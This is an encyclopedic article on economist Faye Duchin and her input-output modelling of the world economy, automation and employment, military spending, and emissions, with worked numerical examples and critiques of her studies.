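# Faye Duchin: Her Career and Work in Input-Output Economics

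## Training, the years with Leontief, and the input-output method

Faye Duchin (born 1944) is an American economist who studies how new technologies and changes in how people live affect employment, trade and the use of natural resources. Her doctorate is in computer science. From 1977 she worked at New York University with Wassily Leontief, who had won the 1973 Nobel prize in economics for input-output analysis, and in 1985 she succeeded him as head of his research institute. In her best-known work, *The Future Impact of Automation on Workers* (1986), she and Leontief calculated how the spread of computers might change the number of workers the United States needed. In later books and papers, she applied the same family of models to the environment, households and the world's limited supplies of land, water and minerals. In most of this work, Duchin describes technologies industry by industry,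 then computes how the whole economy would change if firms adopted them.

Duchin grew up in Bayonne, New Jersey, and came to economics indirectly. She earned a bachelor's degree in psychology from Cornell University in 1965, studied mathematics at the Sorbonne in Paris for several years, and completed her doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973. In a short account of her career, she recalls that the city of Berkeley had just passed a rent control law and that her dissertation dealt with its economic implications. The dissertation, *Rents, Rent Control, and Non-Profit Rent Schedules: Analysis and Computer Simulation*, took a rule as given and computed its effects, which is fairly close to what she later did with whole economies.

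From 1974 to 1977 Duchin was an economist at Mathematica, a research firm in Princeton, New Jersey. Her published curriculum vitae lists neither a bachelor's nor a master's degree in economics from Berkeley. Academic Influence's profile, *Faye Duchin*, credits her with both, but there is no reason to prefer it to the curriculum vitae.

### How an input-output model works

Economists had long held that every part of an economy depends on every other part, and Léon Walras had expressed the idea in algebra in 1874. According to a memorial minute that Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences placed on record in 2002, nobody before Leontief had tried to fill in the numbers. Leontief made the task manageable in the 1930s by assuming that each industry uses its inputs in fixed proportions. Under this assumption, a steel mill uses the same amounts of ore, coke and labour for each ton of steel, even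 if coke becomes expensive. Industries do substitute some inputs for others, but Leontief assumed that a typical industry does this little enough to ignore.

A technical coefficient is the amount of one input that an industry uses per unit of its output. Leontief (1980), in *The World Economy of the Year 2000*, compared an industry's full column of coefficients to a recipe. In the American input-output table for 1972, a dollar's worth of livestock products required 26 cents of other livestock products, 23 cents of crops, 12 cents of processed food, and small amounts of many other inputs.

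What an industry produces goes either to other industries or to final demand, that is, to households, government, investors and foreigners. Let x be the list of total outputs, y the list of final demands, and A the table of technical coefficients, with one column for each industry. Then Ax is what the industries use up among themselves, and the accounts have to balance:

x − Ax = y

An analyst who knows final demand can solve this for output:

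x = (I − A)⁻¹ y

where I is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1. Employment comes last. Multiply each industry's output by its labour coefficient (workers per unit of output) and add up.

In a hypothetical economy with two industries, manufacturing uses 0.2 units of manufactures and 0.4 units of services to make one unit of output, while the service industry uses 0.3 units of manufactures and 0.1 of services. The matrix A has the rows (0.2, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.1). Final users want 60 units of manufactures and 30 of services. The inverse matrix (I − A)⁻¹ has the rows (1.5, 0.5) and (0.67, 1.33), so manufacturing must produce 1.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 30 = 105 units and services 0.67 × 60 + 1.33 × 30 = 80. If manufacturing needs 0.2 workers per unit and services 0.5, the economy employs 61 people.

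| | Used by manufacturing | Used by services | Final demand | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufactures | 21 | 24 | 60 | 105 |
| Services | 42 | 8 | 30 | 80 |
| Value added (wages, profits, taxes) | 42 | 48 | | 90 |
| Workers | 21 | 40 | | 61 |

Factories have to make 105 units of manufactures to supply final users with 60, because production uses up the other 45. Value added and final purchases both total 90 units. Each column of the inverse matrix shows how much every sector must produce, directly and indirectly, to deliver one more unit of a product to final users. One more unit of manufactures takes 1.5 units of manufacturing output and 0.67 of services. In the actual data for 1972, one more dollar of final sales of livestock took $1.46 of livestock output and 37 cents of crops. Leontief pointed out that the American inverse table, which has 79 producing sectors, contains no zeros,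 which means that every sector contributes to every product, if only indirectly.

Now suppose that service firms automate. Their labour coefficient falls from 0.5 to 0.4, but they lease more equipment, so their use of manufactures rises from 0.3 to 0.36 per unit. With final demand unchanged, manufacturing output rises to 112.5, service output rises to 83.3, and employment is about 56. The economy loses about 5 jobs. This is fewer than the 8 jobs that service firms would cut if they still produced 80 units, each requiring a tenth of a worker less, because more workers are needed to make the equipment and supply its makers.

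That difference is the argument for the method, but the example also shows its main weakness. The figures 0.4 and 0.36 came from outside the model, and so did the decision to keep final demand unchanged. If automation made services cheaper and households bought more of them, the results would not change until the analyst changed y by hand. A scenario is a stated set of such assumptions about future technology and demand. Its results hold if the assumptions do, and it is not a forecast. A parallel set of equations uses the same coefficients to set each product's price so that it covers the cost of inputs plus wages and profit, but in the basic model those prices do not affect what anyone buys.

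### The institute and the World Model

Computing power limited Leontief's work from the beginning. He divided the American economy into nine sectors for his first model because the mechanical computer he used at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology could solve at most nine simultaneous equations, which took three or four hours. In 1975, close to compulsory retirement at Harvard, he moved to New York University and founded the Institute for Economic Analysis. By then he was working on a system of 2,625 equations.

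The United Nations commissioned the World Model, a multi-region input-output model of the world economy, in 1973, with money from the Netherlands. According to Resources' *The stubborn gap between rich and poor nations*, the study was meant to examine how resource and environmental problems would affect the UN's development strategy, and to provide a general model that the UN and others could use afterwards. Leontief built it with Anne Carter and Peter Petri, and their report came out in 1976. Duchin arrived the following year and inherited the model.

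The model divides the world into 15 regions, each with its own input-output table of 48 sectors, eight major pollutants and five kinds of pollution abatement. Each region has 175 equations and 275 variables, which makes 2,625 equations in all. Because there are more variables than equations, the analyst must fix some variables before solving, and different choices give different scenarios. For example, a run might set growth rates and compute the resulting foreign debt, or limit the debt and compute growth.

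The model links regions through an imaginary world pool for each traded good. Each region imports from the pool a fixed percentage of the amount it uses, and each exporting region supplies a fixed share of the pool. A region that supplies a fifth of the world's steel exports still supplies a fifth if the total doubles or halves. The model therefore does not need to track which regions sell to which. It also has no mechanism for shifting production to the region that could do it most cheaply, a matter Duchin returned to in her later models of trade.

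Leontief called the World Model dynamic, meaning that industries also order the capital goods they need to expand or replace capacity over time. A second table lists these requirements. In the American figures for 1972, each extra dollar of crop-growing capacity required about 32 cents' worth of farm machinery. To represent technical change, the team prepared sets of coefficients for increasingly advanced technologies and swapped them in as the calculation moved from 1970 to 1980, 1990 and 2000.

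The model's data were much weaker than its equations. National tables existed for dozens of countries, but their classifications and prices were inconsistent. Only eight countries had properly comparable prices, so, as Fontela (2000) explains in *Leontief and the Future of the World Economy*, the team estimated how coefficients vary with income per head across those eight and applied the relationship to whole regions. Emilio Fontela had been a member of the expert group that reviewed the report before its release. The group wanted a better account of how prices form, trade flows between specific pairs of regions, trade that responds to price, and more developed dynamics. Fontela nevertheless thought the model was more transparent than its rivals because it was essentially an accounting machine, and for the same reason he thought the user bore most of the responsibility for its results.

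Two of the UN scenarios show how much the results depended on what the analyst fixed. In 1970 output per head in the developed countries was 12 times that in the developing ones. Scenario X set growth at 4.0 percent a year for the developed countries and 7.2 percent for the developing ones, which would reduce the ratio to 7.7 by 2000. The annual trade deficit of the middle-income Latin American region would then rise from $0.4 billion to nearly $85 billion. Scenario A instead required the poorer regions to balance their international payments with normal flows of capital, and used the model to calculate growth. Under those conditions the developing countries would grow by 5.4 percent a year, and the ratio would fall only to 11.2.

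Actual growth from 1970 to 2000 was far slower than in either scenario, at 2.5 percent a year for developed countries and 4.1 percent for developing countries by Fontela's figures. Output per head grew at nearly the same pace in both groups, 2.0 and 1.9 percent, so the gap between them stayed about the same. Scenario A overestimated growth but was roughly right about the gap. That is a respectable result for a conditional calculation, though one of the two scenarios was always likely to come close because together they covered most of the plausible outcomes.

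The expert group had also wanted the UN to keep the model going permanently, but the UN did not want to pay for refinements, and its project gradually shifted towards shorter-term forecasting. Further runs, including some with alternative population forecasts, took place at Leontief's institute instead. Fontela describes Duchin as Leontief's partner in these runs. In a 1980 article, Leontief reported a curious result from similar work. When either the rich or the poor regions shift from low to high population growth, their own income per head falls and that of the other group rises. His explanation was that a larger population lowers a region's average income but raises its total output and trade, and its trading partners gain from the extra trade.

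### Solving the equations

Duchin's training suited her to the job of making a system of this size run at reasonable cost on the computers of the late 1970s. She wrote her first paper on the problem with the mathematician Daniel Szyld; both were affiliated with the institute and with New York University's Courant Institute of Mathematical Sciences. Duchin and Szyld (1979), in *Application of sparse matrix techniques to inter-regional input-output analysis*, started from the fact that the matrix for a multi-region economy is almost all zeros. Brazilian farms, for example, buy fertiliser, fuel and transport within their own region or from the world pool, so they have no direct entry in the Japanese table. The World Model's full matrix has 15 regional blocks down the diagonal, a strip of export coefficients along the right-hand side, a strip of import coefficients along the bottom, and zeros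 everywhere else.

A full matrix with 2,625 rows and columns has about 6.9 million entries, while 15 separate blocks of 175 by 175 have about 460,000, one fifteenth as many. Using separate blocks reduces the computation even more, because the work of solving equations by ordinary elimination grows with the cube of their number. Solving the full system takes roughly 6 billion multiplications, while solving the 15 blocks separately takes about 27 million, or 1/225 as many. The trade links add back some of that work.

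Duchin and Szyld recommended writing the entire system as a single equation, Mx = b, and dividing M into blocks that follow the economic structure, with at least one block for each region. A block factorization replaces the large problem with several small ones. In a system shaped like the World Model, the program can first solve each region separately, leaving its trade as an unknown. It substitutes those solutions into the trade equations, which leaves a much smaller system for the world pools. It then solves that system and uses the result to calculate the regional outputs. For the small problems, Duchin and Szyld advised using cheap existing subroutines that also exploit the zeros inside each block. No packaged program did the block factorization, so users had to write that code themselves.

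They gave no single figure for the gain, because it depends on where the zeros fall, but wrote that the savings "can be enormous". The paper contains no new economics, but it was of practical importance to Duchin's later work, because a scenario is useful only in comparison with others, and comparing them requires running the model more than once. The two continued to work together, and in 1985 published a dynamic input-output model designed to prevent the negative outputs that earlier versions could produce.

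### *Military Spending*

Input-output models are well suited to studying military expenditure, a part of final demand with an unusual mix of purchases. Cutting it reduces orders to some industries and, if the money is spent elsewhere, increases orders to others. In the two-industry economy above, moving 10 units of final demand from manufactures to services would raise employment from 61 to a little over 62. Leontief had worked on the effects of military spending for two decades. *The Economic Effects of Disarmament*, which he wrote with Marvin Hoffenberg for Scientific American in 1961, applied the method to the sales and jobs that would be affected if the United States spent its military budget on other things.

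*Military Spending: Facts and Figures, Worldwide Implications and Future Outlook* (1983, 124 pages) was Duchin's first book with Leontief. According to Blackwell's, it applies the input-output model to trends in disarmament, the arms trade, weapons production and military budgets, and projects their effects on the world economy and national economies. Duchin also published an article on the economic consequences of military spending and a chapter on the World Model that year, according to her *Publications*.

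Leontief's 1980 article reports a calculation of the same type, an arms-limitation scenario run on the World Model. The figures here are from that article, not the book, which came out three years later. World military spending was then more than $450 billion a year. In the baseline, every region kept spending the same fraction of its income on the military as in 1970, with the Soviet Union and the United States kept level with each other. The arms-limitation scenario cut the two superpowers' combined spending in 2000 to two-thirds of the baseline, and cut other countries' spending by 25 percent in 1990 and 40 percent in 2000. Each region spent its savings first on its own civilian needs, but the developed regions gave 15 percent of theirs as development aid in 1990 and 25 percent in 2000.

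In the arms-limitation scenario, income per head in the poor regions without natural resources grew considerably faster than in the baseline, and their trade deficit was smaller. The developed regions also ended up richer. Leontief compared this with a scenario in which rich regions lent enough to halve the income gap by 2000. By then, the exports of the resource-poor regions would cover only a quarter of their imports, and the developed regions would be committing 3.1 percent of their national product to the effort, compared with less than 1 percent when he was writing. He doubted that anyone would do it, and judged arms limitation "by far the most promising" of the three scenarios.

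The ranking largely reflects the scenario's assumption that every dollar taken from the military goes to civilian consumption, investment or aid, which necessarily increases them. The model leaves out the years in which a tank factory stands idle or its engineers look for work, and it doesn't address whether governments would sign such an agreement. It does estimate the size of the effects and check that the extra consumption, investment and trade are consistent with what each region can produce.

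### The succession of 1985

Sources differ on when Leontief stopped directing the institute. According to the minute from Harvard University, he directed it until he retired, 17 years after coming to New York, which would be 1992. In both her account of her career and her curriculum vitae, Duchin lists herself as director from 1985 to 1996, the year she left for Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute.

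Duchin's date is more reliable because she held the post herself. The minute was written after Leontief's death by colleagues from the university he had left 27 years earlier, and it covers his New York period in only a few lines. It also gives his birth as St. Petersburg in 1906, but he was born in Munich in 1905. Most likely it confuses the end of his directorship with his retirement from New York University. Duchin's curriculum vitae also contains an error, as it lists her as associate director for exactly the years in which she was director. This leaves it unclear when she became Leontief's deputy, but it does not affect the date of the handover, which she states separately in her other account. By her account, she and Leontief continued to collaborate after the handover until 1996, when he was past ninety.

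## The 1986 study of automation and employment

In the early 1980s Duchin and Leontief asked how many workers the United States would need, and in which occupations, if firms kept adopting computers until 2000. The National Science Foundation supported the work. The institute issued the results as *The impacts of automation on employment, 1963-2000* (1984). The book that followed, *The Future Impact of Automation on Workers* (Leontief and Duchin, 1986), discusses automation in general and then covers manufacturing, office work, education and health care.

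Leontief and Duchin defined automation as computer-based equipment only: robots, computers, computer-controlled machine tools, electronic office machines and electronic teaching devices. In *Clerical Employment and Technological Change*, Hunt and Hunt (1986) stress the importance of this limit. Leontief and Duchin assumed that all other technology, including tractors, seeds and trucks, stayed as it was in 1980.

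### Turning expert knowledge into coefficients

Duchin explained the method in a July 1982 paper for a workshop of the Office of Technology Assessment, an agency that advised the US Congress. Her group began with the technology when projecting input-output coefficients. Many large forecasting models already contained input-output tables, but she pointed out that their builders usually projected the coefficients with a statistical formula and made little effort to work out what technology the results implied.

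Three tables described the economy in each year: technical coefficients (A), capital requirements (B) and labour coefficients for each occupation (L). In 1982 the model had 85 industries and 54 occupations. The finished study had 89 industries, according to the National Academies' *Technology and Employment* (1987). The team used official tables for past years, after much work to reconcile their classifications, and wrote case studies for future years, drawing on the business and technical press, private market research and interviews.

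The latest official input-output table was for 1972, when robots were still too rare to have much effect on the figures. The team therefore interviewed people in the robot industry, including the president and the personnel manager of a major manufacturer. It treated robot manufacturing as a separate industry, even though a car company might build robots for its own plants, and estimated what that industry would buy and whom it would employ in about 1990. It then projected robot purchases for 45 other industries. In each of these it identified seven occupations in which robots would displace workers and two in which they would create work, and estimated the percentage change in each labour coefficient. The team substituted the new numbers for the old ones in the three tables for 1990 and, where necessary, for earlier years.

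Many of these numbers were guesses, so Duchin planned to vary them. In one trial run, firms needed an extra mechanic for every three robots instead of every six. In another, each industry bought twice as many robots.

The official price index was also a poor guide for computers, since it implied that their real price had not changed in two decades. The team instead assumed that the price fell by 10 percent a year, so the same money would buy about eight times as much computing after 20 years.

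Education and health care posed a different problem because nobody had a good measure of what a school or a hospital produces. Duchin's group started with education because it employs many people and trains and retrains the rest of the workforce, and because she thought its data would be easier to improve than those of most services. The team redefined the unit of output and separated public education from health care and nonprofit organisations in the capital tables. Health care had its own case study. Duchin also wanted to add a population model later to improve the projections of demand for schooling and medical care.

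About three decades later, in *A Dynamic Input-Output Model for Evaluating Strategies about Global Development and Sustainability*, Duchin described the study's data as "rough estimates" and proposed ways to improve on them.

### Investment and the problem of negative output

In the two-industry example, service firms leased their new equipment and paid for it year by year. Most firms buy equipment, which calls for a dynamic model. In the standard version, which Watkins, in *Dynamic Input-Output Analysis*, sets out, output has three uses:

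x(t) = A x(t) + B [x(t+1) − x(t)] + y(t)

The middle term is investment. Industries that will produce more next year order the extra capital this year, and y now covers only the remaining final demand.

In the equation, a small imbalance can drive output below zero or upwards without limit. For example, an economy might have one industry, which uses up half its own output (A = 0.5), needs one unit of capital for each unit of yearly output (B = 1) and faces a final demand of 50. If it produces 100, everything balances and investment is zero. If it starts at 99, it has 49.5 left after its own use, half a unit too little for final users. The equation makes up the difference with an investment of −0.5, as if the industry could turn half a unit of machinery back into consumer goods. With less capital, it produces 98.5 the next year. The gap between output and 100 widens by half every year, so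 output is negative after 12 years. If output starts at 101, it grows without limit. Braden (1981), in *System Dynamics and Input-Output Analysis*, traced this behaviour to positive feedback in the rule for investment.

Duchin and Szyld dealt with the problem in 1985 by separating an industry's capacity from its output, which the standard equation treats as equal. In their model, capacity is the most an industry can produce, and some of it can stand idle. An industry orders new capital for expansion only when it expects to outgrow its capacity, so investment cannot be negative. The inverse matrix from the basic model has no negative entries either, so outputs cannot be negative as long as final demand is not.

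Szyld also studied balanced growth, a positive solution of the older model in which all industries expand at the same rate. Earlier proofs that this solution exists relied on unrealistic restrictions on A or B. Szyld (1985), in *Conditions for the Existence of a Balance Growth Solution*, showed that it exists if every sector depends on all the others for either its current or its capital inputs. This requirement is weaker because an industry that buys no steel for its products may still need steel for its buildings.

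The automation study was the first application of the 1985 model. The model suited the subject because computers create and eliminate jobs at different times. If firms are to have a given number of robots in 1990, workers must make them in the late 1980s, and the model includes those workers in employment for those earlier years.

### Four scenarios

In the baseline scenario, firms kept using 1980 technology until the end of the century. In two others, they adopted computer-based equipment after 1980, slowly in one and quickly in the other. All three scenarios used the Bureau of Labor Statistics' forecast of final demand, with some extra investment in computers. Hunt and Hunt note that even with fast automation, the economy needed more workers than it was likely to have. Leontief and Duchin therefore added a fourth scenario, which kept the technology and mix of demand from the fast case but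 reduced total demand until jobs matched the expected labour force.

According to the National Academies' summary of the main result, widespread use of computers would leave employment in 2000 about 8 to 12 percent below the level needed to produce the same output with unchanged technology. That level would have required more workers than the country could have supplied, so savings of this size would mostly have relieved a labour shortage. Leontief and Duchin concluded that automation would not cause dramatic unemployment by 2000 if the economy moved smoothly from old technologies to new ones. This conclusion depended heavily on the government's demand forecast. With the same coefficients but slower growth in demand, the model would have projected unemployment.

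A smooth transition was a demanding condition, because the mix of occupations changed much more than the total. Hunt and Hunt calculated the changes between 1982 and 1995 in the full-employment scenario, from data that Duchin gave them:

| Occupation | 1982 (thousands) | 1995 (thousands) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals | 16,292 | 25,858 | +58.7% |
| Managers | 11,218 | 12,484 | +11.3% |
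| All clerical workers | 18,032 | 17,786 | −1.4% |
| Secretaries | 4,951 | 4,592 | −7.2% |
| Office machine operators | 811 | 224 | −72.4% |
| Bank tellers | 494 | 404 | −18.2% |
| Cashiers | 1,568 | 2,186 | +39.4% |
| Service workers | 12,909 | 20,023 | +55.1% |
| Farmers and farm workers | 3,270 | 4,761 | +45.6% |
| All occupations | 107,284 | 143,753 | +34.0% |

If clerical jobs had grown as fast as all jobs, there would have been about 24 million of them in 1995, over 6 million more than in the scenario.

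Most of that difference comes from assumptions about office machines, which Leontief and Duchin stated in enough detail for readers to redo the arithmetic. They assumed that a word processor saves 80 percent of the labour in typing, that typists only type, and that 70 percent of typists would have one by 1990. On average, a given amount of typing would then need 56 percent less labour (0.7 × 0.8). They also assumed that 24 percent of secretaries type full time and the rest spend a fifth of their time typing. Typing therefore takes up 39 percent of secretaries' hours, and word processors reduce the labour needed for a given amount of secretarial work by about 22 percent. Networks linking office machines would save more labour.

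The 80 percent figure came from a 1978 article in the magazine *Administrative Management*, according to which word processing could raise output by 500 to 1,000 percent. Leontief and Duchin also cited studies that found smaller savings, up to 50 percent in a Wall Street law firm and 20 percent in a research organisation. With 50 percent in the calculation, the saving for secretaries is 14 percent, and with 20 percent it is under 6 percent. Hunt and Hunt complained that Leontief and Duchin used the most optimistic estimate without discussing why the others were less reasonable. The complaint is fair, and it matters more than any defect in the equations because clerical workers were the largest group in the table.

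Robots mattered less. In a separate 1985 input-output study, reviewed by the National Academies, David Howell estimated that robots would displace between 168,000 and 718,000 American jobs by 1990. Even the higher figure was only 0.7 percent of total employment in 1986. In its chapter *Effects of Programmable Automation on Employment*, the Office of Technology Assessment said that programmable automation would reduce the number of manufacturing jobs but would not necessarily cause significant national unemployment in the 1980s or even the 1990s.

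### The debate about artificial intelligence

While the study was under way, Duchin took part in a panel on artificial intelligence, occupations and the distribution of income at the 1983 international AI conference in Karlsruhe. The panel appears in the proceedings as Nilsson, Cook and colleagues' *Artificial Intelligence* (1983). Its authors include Duchin, the AI researcher Nils Nilsson, the computer scientist Alan Kay and the philosopher Margaret Boden.

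Nilsson (1984), in *Artificial Intelligence, Employment, and Income*, argued that AI would drastically reduce the need for human toil, and that people should welcome this because most would rather spend their time on something other than their present jobs. He attributed the widespread fear of the change to one economic and one psychological cause, and thought the hard part would be moving to an economy that needs much less human labor.

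Boden also foresaw a large loss of jobs but was less cheerful. In her paper for Trappl and Vasko's *Papers for Task Force Meeting on Future and Impacts of Artificial Intelligence* (1983), she wrote that traditional manufacturing and clerical jobs would be "decimated". She expected new jobs in computing, care, education and leisure, but could not tell whether there would be enough, because AI could in principle do any job that doesn't require personal contact. She also expected societies to need new ways of sharing work and distributing income.

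In her 1982 paper, Duchin set out what an analyst would have to know before making such a prediction: which industries will buy the machines, how many they will buy, who will build and repair them, and which workers the machines will replace. She made no such prediction herself. The completed study gives some reason to doubt Nilsson's premise, at least for the period to 2000, because its projections showed too few workers to produce the output that the government expected. The study is much less informative about income, since an economy can employ everyone while most of the gains go to the owners of machines, and employment totals would not show this.

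Leontief was more pessimistic in public than in the book he wrote with Duchin. *Automation and Job Loss* (The Conversable Economist, 2016) describes a 1982 essay in which he began with the Luddites, the English hand-weavers who broke textile machines, and went on to mechanisation in farming, mining, manufacturing, commerce and offices. *The impact of technology on labor markets* (Works, 2017) counts him with John Maynard Keynes among the economists who foresaw technological unemployment. Duchin later returned to the study as a modeller. Her abstract on the dynamic model discusses inequality and the environment but does not mention AI. She also contributed to a conference session for the fiftieth anniversary of Leontief's Nobel prize, where Serrano presented the book and archive material in *The essentials of Leontief and Duchin (1986)*.

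### Objections to the study

Critics found the projection for farm workers the easiest to attack. American farm employment had been falling for decades, yet in the table it rises by 46 percent. Computers do little farm work, and Leontief and Duchin allowed no other source of higher productivity, so farms in the model could meet growing demand for food only by adding workers. Hunt and Hunt called the result an artifact, and the National Academies thought the study's most serious defect was combining a model of the whole economy with progress in a single technology.

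Duchin's 1982 paper contains a reply, since it defines a scenario as an experiment that addresses a specific question. One purpose of an experiment is to isolate the change of interest. The assumption that farming would stand still was not meant as a forecast. Because everything else is held constant, the difference between the baseline and the automated scenarios measures the effect of computers alone.

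The reply is more convincing for the 8 to 12 percent than for the table. A percentage difference between two scenarios need not change much if both leave out the same improvements in farming, but such omissions directly affect the count of farm workers in 1995 and the finding that jobs would outnumber workers. If other technologies had raised output per worker by just 1 percent a year from 1980, the economy would have needed 18 percent fewer workers in 2000 for the same output, a bigger reduction than the one from computers. Hunt and Hunt wanted a baseline that included past productivity trends, which would have kept the experiment and made its results more useful to a government. They still considered the study a significant advance, and noted that the Bureau of Labor Statistics was less open about its own assumptions.

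Hunt and Hunt also objected to the office figures. Leontief and Duchin assumed that word processors would create no lasting extra work once managers had learned to run them properly. Hunt and Hunt found this untenable, because firms buy word processors partly to produce more drafts, more form letters and more up-to-date reports. They also argued that a firm with one secretary will not dismiss that secretary just because typing takes less time, and that many banks and insurers already had the equipment and had therefore already made those labour savings.

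The more general problem is that, as in the basic model, prices do not affect what customers buy, and cheaper computers do not lead firms to replace more labour than the experts predicted. The two-industry economy would regain the 5 or so jobs it lost to automation only if final purchases of services rose by about a quarter, from 30 units to about 37.6. If each worker earns 1 unit and firms pass on all their savings, the price of services falls by less than 6 percent. The percentage rise in purchases would therefore have to be more than four times the percentage fall in price, which is possible for a new product but unlikely for an old one.

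In work described by the National Academies, Robert Levy and colleagues studied five industries over the period 1960 to 1980. Technical change lowered prices and raised sales enough to increase total employment in coal mining, iron mining and aluminium, but not in steel and cars. At the 1982 workshop, Levy and Louis Jacobson had argued against tracing individual technologies at all. In their data for steel and cars, a simple time trend led to much the same conclusions about employment as direct measures of the new equipment, at far less cost. But a trend is of little use for a technology that has only just arrived, which was the case Duchin had in mind.

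Later modellers tried to separate the two effects. In *Some Employment, Income, and Occupational Effects of Microelectronic-Based Technical Change*, McCurdy simulated the spread of microelectronics in Canada and divided the shifts between occupations into those from changes in production and those from changes in final demand. Duchin later built models that choose among several technologies for the same product.

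### Employment in 2000 and the role of demand

Official surveys counted about 99.5 million Americans at work in 1982, 125 million in 1995 and 137 million in 2000, when unemployment averaged 4 percent. Dramatic unemployment had not arrived, as Leontief and Duchin expected. Their full-employment scenario was too high, however. It had employment growing by 34 percent from 1982 to 1995, and the actual increase was about 25 percent. (The growth rates are easier to compare than the totals, since the study's figure for 1982 was already 8 million above the official count.)

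None of this tests the estimate of 8 to 12 percent, because nobody can observe an American economy that reached 2000 with the technology of 1980. But researchers could test the separate technical assumptions behind it, for example by checking how many typists had word processors in 1990 and how much time the machines saved. That is an advantage of building a projection this way, even when some of the assumptions turn out to be wrong.

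Economists who study AI and jobs have returned to final demand, which Leontief and Duchin took from a government forecast. The economist James Bessen found that employment in textiles, steel and cars grew for a long time despite rapid technical change, because demand at first rose strongly as prices fell. Employment shrank once demand stopped responding. He expects the effect of AI to depend on demand in the same way. Demand can also fall if displaced workers have less to spend. If the automated service firms in the two-industry economy keep their prices unchanged and each worker still earns 1 unit, total income remains 90 units, but wages fall from 61 to 55.8 and profits and taxes together rise by 5.2. Holding final demand constant is then correct only if the recipients spend all of that increase. If they spend half, and purchases of both products fall in proportion, the economy loses another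 1.6 jobs in the first round, and more as those workers cut their own spending.

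## Testing sustainable development and describing households

An input-output model handles pollution in the same way as employment, with an emission coefficient (the weight of a pollutant that an industry releases per unit of output) in place of the labour coefficient. The World Model had covered pollutants from the beginning, but Duchin made much more use of this feature after she became director in 1985. She published a paper on energy use and atmospheric pollution in 1989, and more than a dozen others on the environment by 1996. Her main co-author in these years was Glenn-Marie Lange, a colleague at the institute, with whom she had first published in 1987.

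### The test of the Brundtland report

In 1987 a UN commission under Gro Harlem Brundtland, the prime minister of Norway, published *Our Common Future*. It defined sustainable development as meeting the needs of the present without making future generations less able to meet theirs. The commission held that economic growth and environmental protection could be compatible if the world used energy and materials more efficiently.

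Duchin and Lange spent three years checking this claim before the Earth Summit, the UN's environment conference in Rio de Janeiro in June 1992. Their report for the UN, written with Knut Thonstad and Annemarth Idenburg, became the book *The Future of the Environment* (1994). The same year, Duchin became a Boutros Boutros-Ghali scholar, an honour for contributions to economic development and the environment.

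*Input-Output Analysis and Industrial Ecology* (Duchin 1994) briefly summarizes the study's main assumptions and results. The team used a World Model of 16 regions, one more than the original, to calculate emissions of carbon dioxide, sulphur oxides and nitrogen oxides up to 2020. In the main scenario, developing countries grew at a moderate rate and rich countries at a modest one, and all countries rapidly adopted modern technologies that save energy and materials or reduce emissions. The scenario was optimistic about how fast these technologies would spread, but it did not rely on new inventions, since firms had already proved the technologies commercially.

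As in the automation study, the team built the coefficients from case studies. It chose activities that use a lot of energy: electricity generation, energy conservation in industry, household energy use, motor vehicles, metals, construction and its materials, paper, and chemicals. For each one, it listed the techniques in use in every region and those that might replace them. Suppose a region's power stations convert 33 percent of the energy in coal into electricity, and new ones convert 40 percent. When the new stations have replaced the old, the coal coefficient and carbon emissions per unit of electricity are both 17.5 percent lower. But if the region uses twice as much electricity by then, its emissions from power stations are 65 percent higher than before.

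Much the same happened in the results for the whole world:

| World emissions (million tonnes) | 1980 | 1990 | 2000 | 2010 | 2020 | Developing countries' share, 1980 | Developing countries' share, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon | 4,730 | 5,632 | 7,001 | 8,173 | 9,718 | 19% | 46% |
| Sulphur oxides | 125.0 | 127.3 | 140.8 | 147.3 | 157.2 | 19% | 51% |
| Nitrogen oxides | 69.0 | 78.2 | 96.6 | 113.7 | 135.8 | 21% | 51% |

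(Duchin labels the first row carbon dioxide, but the figures fit the weight of the carbon alone. A tonne of carbon makes about 3.7 tonnes of carbon dioxide.)

In a scenario that already included the better technologies, carbon emissions rose by 73 percent between 1990 and 2020. To hold them at the 1990 level, the world would have had to emit 42 percent less in 2020. Rich countries could not have closed this gap alone. Even if they had stopped emitting carbon by 2020, the other regions would have emitted about 6.4 billion tonnes that year, more than the whole world did in 1990.

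In *The Future of the Environment*, Duchin and Lange concluded that recycling, greater fuel efficiency and similar adjustments would not be enough, and that environmental damage would continue unless the world changed its technologies much more. In her summary, Duchin called for dramatically reducing fossil fuel use and for changing consumption as well as production.

### How well the results held up

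Duchin could compare the 1980 figures with other estimates, at least for sulphur. The World Model gave 23.8 million tonnes for the Soviet Union, nearly twice the official 12.8 million but close to an independent researcher's estimate of 25 million. For Eastern Europe it gave 25.7 million tonnes, while the highest total from official sources was about 14 million. Duchin thought it safe to conclude that the official estimates were unrealistically low in both cases. The evidence is better for the Soviet Union, because she had no independent estimate for Eastern Europe.

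The scenario's total of 9.7 billion tonnes of carbon for 2020 was close to actual emissions, but only because two large errors cancelled out. The world emitted about 9.5 billion tonnes from fossil fuels that year, when the pandemic reduced travel and production, and about 10 billion the year before. After the Soviet bloc collapsed, its former members emitted less than half as much as in the scenario. China alone emitted nearly 3 billion tonnes, while the scenario had about 3.5 billion for China and most of the other poorer countries together.

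World sulphur emissions, by contrast, fell well below their 1980 level, largely because power stations installed equipment that removes sulphur from their exhaust gases at a tolerable cost. The Brundtland commission's confidence in technology was therefore more justified for sulphur than for carbon.

Jae Edmonds, a researcher at Pacific Northwest Laboratories, reviewed *The Future of the Environment* and praised its data, its case studies and the discipline of a model whose physical and financial accounts have to balance (Edmonds 1995). Edmonds also noted, without meaning it as a criticism, that the analysis stops at the factory smokestack. It leaves out farm emissions, changes in land use, and the effects of pollution on the climate and on wildlife. This is a serious limit, because Duchin herself came to believe that many of the most important problems in developing countries concerned water,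 soil, farming, forests and fisheries.

Edmonds criticised the ending. After 13 chapters full of data, the book finishes with a case study of transport and has no concluding chapter, and Edmonds thought the leap from these details to a verdict on sustainable development was too great. The emission totals are enough to show that this particular set of technologies would not stabilise carbon, but not what a better result would cost or which goods people would have to give up for it. Edmonds wanted the book to discuss these trade-offs.

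Thirty years is also a short period for studying climate change, as Edmonds noted. *Prosperity within limits* (2026), a working paper from the World Inequality Lab, examines a similar question over a period extending to 2100. It uses an input-output model to find the conditions under which all countries could reach the same output per head by then while global warming stays below 2°C.

### Industrial ecology and structural economics

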